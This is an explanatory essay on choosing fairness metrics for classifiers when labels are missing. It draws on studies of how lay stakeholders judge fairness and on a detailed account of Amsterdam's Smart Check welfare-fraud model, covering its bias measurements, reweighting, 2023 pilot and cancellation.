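When the labels aren't good enough to estimate the right metric, a team can investigate a random sample of people or report a range of possible values. Demographic parity requires no labels, and it is a reasonable substitute if there is good evidence that the groups' base rates are equal, since a classifier with equal error rates would then flag both groups equally often. Without such evidence, the team would be choosing a definition of fairness because it is easy to measure.

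The team also needs to decide which groups to compare. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that reporting performance by group is a simple idea but involves many design choices. Some affect the results, and others affect the people whose data the evaluation uses. Barocas and colleagues recommend documenting these choices and the reasons for them.

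Personal experience is a limited guide to which groups matter. Participants in the toolkit study relied on it heavily, and one pointed out that Swedish data seldom include race. An engineer interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues found that a US dataset was a poor match for Black people in Ecuador, and the model did not recognize them well. How the labels were collected can suggest other groups, whether or not the law protects them, such as patients whom doctors seldom test or districts where victims seldom call the police.

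Developers can get help with these decisions. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 21 of 27 respondents would consult legal experts about a fairness problem, and 20 would consult experts in the business area. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a framework by Smith and colleagues that helps practitioners find a suitable category of metric. The people a system affects may not want a single metric, since most participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) did not apply the same one to every feature.

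A team should choose its definition of fairness before it sees the test results, as Amsterdam could have done for its welfare-fraud model. Each of the three classifiers for group B matches group A on two of three rates, so a team that chooses its definition afterwards could call any of them fair.

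## What do the people affected value that a fixed metric leaves out?

A bank could check its credit model by comparing approval rates for women and men. When researchers have asked people outside the development team what to check, those people have often chosen more groups, different metrics and stricter limits. Some have also raised objections that comparing error rates cannot resolve, such as that a model should not exist at all.

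### Choosing metrics for credit decisions

In *I think this is fair*, researchers asked 30 people without training in AI to assess a model that predicts good or bad credit from 20 features in a public German dataset. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the features that mattered to them for fairness, picked a metric for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept. The results cover 26 of them. The other four cared about whether the model used the right features to work out who could afford a loan, and did not assess its outcomes for different groups.

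Participants could choose from a list of metrics or design their own. The 26 of them produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric:

| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction stays the same if one feature, such as gender, changes | 31 | No |
| Participant's own design | Mostly combinations of other metrics | 28 | Varies |
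| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 20 | Yes |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who share a relevant feature, such as credit history | 18 | No |
| Consistency | Similar people get the same prediction | 18 | No |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates, or equal precision | As named | 3 in total | Yes |
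| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | 0 | No |

No participant chose demographic parity, although it is one of the metrics experts use most. Experts who work with this dataset tend to check only age, gender and foreign-worker status, while participants chose six features on average. Fifteen participants included whether an applicant had given a telephone number, and one called it nonsense to judge people by that.

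Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. For the telephone number, the most common choice was counterfactual fairness, because participants thought the number should have no influence. For foreign-worker status, it was equalized odds, which covers applicants with both good and bad credit. For the number of dependents, three people chose conditional statistical parity, and one explained that a bank should also look at a large family's salary or savings. Seven participants designed their own metric for gender.

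Participants tolerated little unfairness. Their average limits for four common pairs were between 3.2% and 6%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. Limits this strict would be hard to check because the test set had only 200 people. In a group with 30 creditworthy members, one extra refusal lowers the true positive rate by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the 3.2% that participants allowed, on average, for equalized odds between foreign and other workers.

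All but one of the 30 recruits had a university degree, and none had a real loan at stake. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, had found similar preferences among 18 people who assessed a model trained on the same data. Nine ranked a metric for individuals first, seven a metric for combinations of attributes, and two a metric for single groups. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same research team ran both studies with similar software.

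### Fairness checks that need no true labels

Of the 128 pairs, 67 use one of three metrics that need no true labels. A model that has learned from biased labels can still pass all three, so these metrics don't solve the problem of missing labels.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a disease. It causes chest pain in 90 of the ill men and 10 of the ill women, and nausea in the other ill people. No healthy person has either symptom. Doctors recognize the disease only when a patient has chest pain, and a classifier trained on their records flags everyone with chest pain.

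The classifier finds 90% of ill men but only 10% of ill women, and four fairness metrics fail to reveal this gap. It has perfect counterfactual fairness because changing a patient's sex never changes the prediction. It satisfies consistency and conditional statistical parity by symptom because people with the same symptom always get the same prediction. It also satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels because it finds all the recorded cases in both sexes.

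Measuring demographic parity, which nobody chose, would show that the classifier flags 9% of men and 1% of women. That gap would give an auditor a reason to check the diagnoses, though it wouldn't prove that the classifier is unfair, since men might really be ill more often.

### Objections that a different metric could meet

Many of people's stated preferences concern which error matters or which groups to compare. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents about a model like the one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. That model gives child abuse hotline staff a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. The researchers asked each participant about three definitions of fairness for each of five attributes, such as the child's age and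 the family's race, which gave 60 answers per definition. Participants supported equalized odds in 40 answers, demographic parity in 26, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 25.

These participants usually gave the same answer for every attribute, unlike those in the credit study. The subject matter may explain the difference, but so may the choices available. Cheng and colleagues asked about three definitions, whereas the credit study offered eight metrics and let participants invent more.

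Several participants who liked the idea of equal error rates objected to making the model less accurate for one group to match another. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticized, and the minimum rates they proposed would meet the objection. Others wanted the model to be most accurate where the most children were at risk, a priority that a team could build in by weighting errors.

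In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 18 people wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit model, and researchers helped by turning their ideas into formulas. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, while experts who use these data usually protect only the young. Three participants asked how often the model refused people with good credit (one minus the true positive rate), although the researchers had not shown them that measure.

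*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* reports interviews with 40 people about software that suggests candidates to recruiters at a Danish agency. Most thought equally qualified candidates should have the same chance, whatever their age or gender. Only one fully supported equal quotas. Several preferred to compare a shortlist with the pool of qualified candidates. If 5 of 25 qualified people were women, for example, recruiters would contact about one woman for every four men.

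A metric can express this rule, but only by relying on recruiters to recognize who is qualified. If recruiters had overlooked half the qualified women, the true pool would be 10 women and 20 men, and a fair shortlist would be one third women instead of one fifth. The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a qualification. Some counted fitting in with a company's culture, while company representatives admitted hiring people because they resembled the existing team. Only nine of the 40 interviewees were job seekers, and 26 worked for the agency.

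### Objections that no outcome metric can meet

Some of the rules people propose concern how a model reaches its predictions. Of the 47 criteria in *Empowering Affected Individuals*, 18 were about which features the model could use or how much weight they could have. Ten of these banned certain features. Another required the model to give gender and age no weight and to rely on credit history more than on anything else. An auditor can't tell from error rates whether a model follows such rules and has to inspect the model itself.

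A ban on using a person's group can conflict with correcting for missing labels. In the clinic, correcting the scores for missed diagnoses required a model that used each patient's group. One parent in the child welfare study suggested that the model should use race only to report disparities. Under that rule, developers could measure a gap between groups but couldn't apply a group-specific correction to anyone's score.

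People also care about how an organization treats them after it makes a decision. Three of the nine Danish job seekers said fairness included hearing why an employer had turned them down. A right to appeal would go further, and two banks with identical error rates treat applicants differently if only one reconsiders refusals. But people can appeal only if they suspect a mistake. Innocent people under investigation know that something is wrong, but a patient wrongly classified as healthy may never find out, so appeals can't replace a search for missed positives.

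The most basic objection is to having the model at all. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the US child welfare system or worked in it. Unlike earlier academic researchers, they asked whether agencies should use predictive models. Most participants opposed the current models because they thought the models made existing problems worse. They suggested using data to evaluate the agencies and their workers, to advise people required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when not to, and to direct help to families before harm occurs. They also proposed changes that required little or no technology.

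Fourteen of these participants were parents with experience of the system, whereas Cheng and colleagues avoided interviewing such parents in Allegheny County for ethical reasons. An organization that trains parent advocates helped recruit many of the parents for the workshops, so they may have been more critical than most. Neither sample shows what affected families in general think. But someone who prefers equal error rates when asked to choose between definitions of fairness may not agree that an agency should use the model.

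### Do people understand the metrics?

Preferences are a poor guide if people misunderstand what they are choosing. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave 349 adults a fairness rule for hiring and tested whether they could apply it. The average score was 53%. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

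Equal opportunity was the hardest rule to understand. Saha and colleagues stated it in terms of qualified candidates who do *not* receive an offer, and people who saw this version scored 11 points lower than those who saw demographic parity. The comparison is rough because they dropped unreliable questions, leaving only four for this rule. Some participants couldn't see why an employer would reject qualified people at all. The rule can also be stated positively, as requiring that equal shares of qualified women and men receive offers, but the researchers did not test that wording.

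People with lower scores were also slightly less likely to dislike the rule. The correlation was very weak (0.11), but it is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as approval.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed four fairness metrics and an overall score for a program that recommends job vacancies. The researchers had built known biases into the data so they could check the participants' answers. Participants chose an attribute, such as gender, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the group within it that the program treated worst. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women".

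Participants could find the worst-off group without understanding the metrics, because the dashboard showed which groups scored lowest. Their median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Their confidence in their understanding correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test score (0.26). Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

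The 18 people who wrote their own credit criteria did much better, averaging 89% on a ten-question quiz. The scores aren't directly comparable, because that quiz was multiple choice and most of the dashboard questions were open-ended. The credit participants also had a researcher with them for about an hour and a half to explain each metric, so their result suggests that lay people can learn this material with enough help.

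Cheng and colleagues also found that participants interpreted the question "Should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" differently. Some took it to mean that equal rates would be enough for fairness. Others thought it meant that fairness required them, or that someone should force the algorithm to produce them. Two people with the same opinion could therefore give opposite answers, so we can't read all 40 answers in favor of equalized odds as support for enforcing it.

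Verheyden and colleagues suggest a short test of understanding before a group gives weight to someone's opinion. That could keep a confident but mistaken person from dominating a discussion. But if scores rise with education, as they did in the study by Saha and colleagues, the test would also give less say to people with less schooling. Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to harm these people disproportionately. It would be fairer to use the test to find out who needs a better explanation.

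### What do participants hear about missing labels?

In the credit study, the researchers reminded participants that the information on screen might reflect biases in the data, the model or the labels. Yet the screen that explained equal opportunity described the recorded label as a person's "real credit". Luo and colleagues' software let users change recorded labels and see the effect on the fairness results. In the clinic's group B, for example, the classifier flags 30 of the 50 people with a diagnosis, a true positive rate of 60%. If a user relabeled 20 undiagnosed, unflagged people as ill, the rate would fall to 30 out of 70, or 43%.

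Two of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed raised unequal reporting themselves. One pointed out that fewer adults see children under five because they are not yet at school. A higher rate of reports about older children would therefore not prove that older children are abused more. The other recognized that some populations might be under-reported but still wanted predictions to match the available data as closely as possible.

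None of these studies compared the choices of people who had and had not heard about missing labels, so we don't know whether the information would change which metric people prefer or whether they would still accept the model. Researchers could test this by showing two sets of participants the same classifier and telling only one set that doctors may have missed half of the ill people in group B.

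### Should the metric be fixed in advance?

Fixing a metric in advance lets a regulator or an organization compare hospitals with each other and from one year to the next, and it gives the public a standard to hold developers to. It also prevents developers from reporting whichever result looks best. If a classifier has an even chance of passing each of five independent fairness tests, it will pass at least one about 97% of the time, so a developer who can choose the test afterwards will almost always have a pass to report.

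A fixed metric can also protect people who would be outvoted. One person in the child welfare study thought that if accuracy had to differ between groups, it should be higher for larger ones, because that would help the most children. The same person also wanted priority for the groups that suffer the most abuse, but a majority might adopt only the preference for larger groups.

On the other hand, a metric chosen far from where an organization will use it may count the wrong error, compare the wrong groups, or rely on labels that local people know to be incomplete. Developers need information like the comment about children under five to correct for missing labels, and the records don't contain it. Such comments may be more useful than a vote on metrics, since people can make them without knowing anything about error rates.

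Much of the conflict disappears if stakeholders choose the metric before anyone sees the test results, and the organization then keeps to it. Stakeholders need time to choose, since 10 of the 26 people in the credit study changed their priorities during a single session. They also need a way to settle disagreements. Luo and colleagues placed people with similar preferences in different teams, asked each team to agree unanimously, and kept a voting method in reserve. The researchers later warned that such negotiations can end in deadlock and are hard to run with many people.

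Audits could also combine a fixed minimum with local additions. Every audit would report the same few error rates for the same basic groups, and the classifier would have to meet a minimum standard for each group. Stakeholders could add groups, metrics or rules about data but couldn't remove anything. The minimum would also have to allow for missing labels. In an earlier example, a classifier found 83% of the recorded cases in a group but only 55% of the true ones, so it would pass a 70% minimum if the auditor used only the records.

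Eight of the people who wrote their own credit criteria proposed requiring a model to pass a certain number of them, and two of the eight wanted it to pass them all. Passing all of them may be impossible, because some definitions conflict when base rates differ between groups. Requiring four out of five is more practical, but a model could then fail the same criterion every year, such as the one that protects minority women. A model should therefore have to pass every criterion that protects a particular group from serious harm, and the flexible rule should apply only to the rest.

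None of these arrangements helps people who object to the model itself, as many did in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops. An organization would have to ask them before building the model, when it can still spend the money on something else. Amsterdam's citizen council also had to consider more than the choice of metric.

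## What happened when Amsterdam chose one definition of fairness?

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. A positive was an application that deserved investigation. Being flagged was a burden because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and the process could delay money that applicants needed.

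The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find a problem in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021.

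Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the people involved. Both come from the same investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, so they aren't independent sources.

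### Labels from past investigations

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

The label was whether a case was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. One employee might see a careless mistake where another saw a reason to investigate. Outcomes also existed only for people whom staff had chosen to investigate. More than 50% of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

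Past bias could have affected the model in two opposite ways. If investigators were too quick to label migrants' cases as investigation worthy, the model would learn to flag similar people. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned of this error. But if caseworkers investigated one group on weaker grounds than others, the model could learn to treat that group more leniently, which is the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described for police searches.

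### The Participation Council's advice

In the fall of 2021, before the first test, the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists the council's objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data out of proportion to the small number of irregular applications. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

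The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city's own figures are roughly consistent with this, because if caseworkers flag 7% of people and more than half of the investigations find nothing wrong, they confirm a problem in at most 3.5% of people. At a rate of 3%, a computer would examine the personal data of 970 honest people for every 30 who had committed fraud. Equal error rates between groups would not answer the objection to examining so many honest people's data.

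The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. This answered part of the first objection, but the council still opposed the project and stopped working with the developers. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it.

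### The chosen metric and the first results

The city decided to equalize the false positive share across groups, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials chose it because an unjustified investigation harms people, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

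The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not deserve an investigation in the denominator. Two equations connect it to the other measures:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

The second equation is easier to use when labels are missing, because an auditor needs true labels only for the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also has to know how many of the others deserved an investigation.

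In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
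| Wrongly flagged, in the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not deserve an investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Under the city's metric, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. If the city had chosen the false discovery rate, it would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants and corrected it in the opposite direction. The size of the gap also depended on the measure. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate was 70% higher.

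The other rates follow from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group with a negative label. This was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates of positive labels were 60% and 47%. The true positive rate was 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants, so a Dutch applicant who deserved an investigation was more likely not to be investigated.

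Equalizing the false positive share would not have given honest applicants in both groups the same risk of being wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had a negative label.

All these figures also depend on the investigators' judgment. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, of whom 177 were labeled as not deserving an investigation. If investigators had wrongly labeled 50 of the other 353 as deserving one, the actual false discovery rate would be 227/530, or 43%. If the labels for Dutch applicants were correct, the model would then be worse for non-Dutch applicants on all four measures.

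The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Bias reversal could explain the difference if caseworkers investigated women and Dutch nationals on weaker grounds. But biased labeling of migrants' cases could also explain why the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

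### How the city corrected the model

The developers corrected the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data. Among cases with a positive label, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among cases with a negative label, they did the reverse.

The model didn't use nationality, so the new weights could affect its scores only through other features. Suppose 100 past cases share a feature, such as several registered addresses. Of these, 80 concern non-Western applicants and 20 concern Western applicants. In each group 60% of the cases have a positive label, so a model that used only this feature would give a score of 0.60. If non-Western cases are then weighted 0.8 when positive and 1.2 when negative, and Western cases 1.2 when positive and 0.8 when negative, the 60 positives count as 52.8 and the 40 negatives as 44.8. The score falls to 52.8/97.6,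 or 0.54, which is below the threshold of 0.56, so the model no longer flags anyone with this feature, whatever their nationality.

In the city's tests, the correction made the chosen metric, false positive share, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases, and men remained more likely to be wrongly flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

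The correction seems to have harmed parents. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the gap grew after the reweighting. One possible reason is that the model gave more weight to features common among Western applicants, which would also have raised parents' scores if many parents shared those features. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, so it could not have found this harm in its own tests.

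### Did another measure have to get worse?

The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. When base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation generally rules out closing every gap at once, but it doesn't rule out narrowing them all. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it calls the increase mathematically guaranteed and claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another under these conditions.

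This example compares two hypothetical corrections to the first model's results for 1,000 people from each group. Both remove flags from 50 non-Dutch applicants, 27 of whom did not deserve an investigation. Correction 1 also flags 24 more Dutch applicants, 13 of them wrongly. Correction 2 instead uses better information to flag 31 more Dutch applicants who deserve an investigation, without wrongly flagging any others.

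| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.9 | 11.4 |

Correction 1 satisfies the city's metric exactly but widens the gap in the false discovery rate, as the real reweighting did. Correction 2 narrows every gap but eliminates none of them.

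Three of the four measures can even be equal across both groups at once. If the model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about 35% of those people, the false positive share would be 14% in both. Only the false positive rate would differ, at 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. The theorem also doesn't apply to the harm to parents, because it concerns different measures for the same groups, and the reweighting affected a group the city hadn't examined.

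### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias changed direction, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Sources differ on when the pilot took place. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, Openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, from April to July. According to the journalists' article, the pilot began with a limited set of applicants, so some of the difference could come from different definitions of the start.

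The sources disagree more seriously about performance. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

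Both accounts could be partly right if they use different measures of false positives. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and are wrong about 40 of them, while a model flags 120 and is wrong about 66. With the model, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 57% to 55%, but 26 more people face an unjustified investigation. The city aimed to reduce the proportion of false positives, which falls in this example, but its research site reports a lower number of them.

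It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible. The Pulitzer Center's article instead describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. The register describes a human check of flagged applications, but that check can't show which unflagged applications a caseworker would have flagged.

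### Why did the bias change direction?

The threshold probably explains why the model flagged too many people. In training data where half the cases are positive, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a 56% chance of being positive. If only 7% of real applicants were positive, and the two populations differed in no other way, someone with the same features would have about a 9% chance. The model would therefore flag many people who were unlikely to deserve an investigation. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but finds the change in the direction of bias harder to explain.

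The reweighting may have overcorrected. The developers had judged the new weights by their results on applications from 2021 and 2022. If applicants in 2023 had different features, weights that balanced the earlier results could have shifted the later ones too far.

The labels could also have changed, because city employees decided during the pilot whether each flag was justified. If they confirmed doubtful flags more readily for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, the false positive share would look lower for non-Dutch applicants even if the model treated both groups alike.

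Some of the differences might be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero. If the rates were 36.6% and 30%, the relative difference would be the same, but it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

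An outside auditor with the confusion matrix for each group could do this calculation with the real numbers. Other questions require individual records, which the city couldn't release under European data protection law. The city gave the journalists totals for eight separate characteristics, including gender, Dutch citizenship and full-time parenthood. These totals can't show how the model treated women with a migration background, for example. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might leave such combined groups worse off. The totals also can't show which features caused the reversal or whether the investigators' decisions were right.

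The city also had trouble reproducing its own results. It couldn't recreate the original division between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found the conclusions substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### How the project ended

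In October 2023 Amsterdam's executive replied to an audit of the city's algorithms with a letter, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The executive agreed to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself and to discuss with the elected city council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but the question of certainty soon decided that project's future.

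In early November, de Zwart advised the city to stop using the model. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it needed the model enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the project wanted about another year to test and improve it. But they couldn't say for certain that the model did not discriminate, and in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot.

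The alderman decided to cancel the project in November 2023, and the elected council agreed on April 17, 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the cancellation to the fall of 2024, but both the city's account and the newsroom's own technical analysis place the alderman's decision in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

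The alderman stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The Participation Council had asked for that outcome 20 months earlier, but its objection to searching so many people's data for so little fraud would have applied even to a model with no bias.

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the final vote. The reason given in the official decision was that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* sets rules for a new advisory council with up to twelve seats, at least six of them for clients or representatives of their organizations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

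Caseworkers again decide which applications to investigate, although the city's own analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by returning to this process, the city also chose to accept its biases. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

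De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The people it flagged would be offered money rather than investigated.
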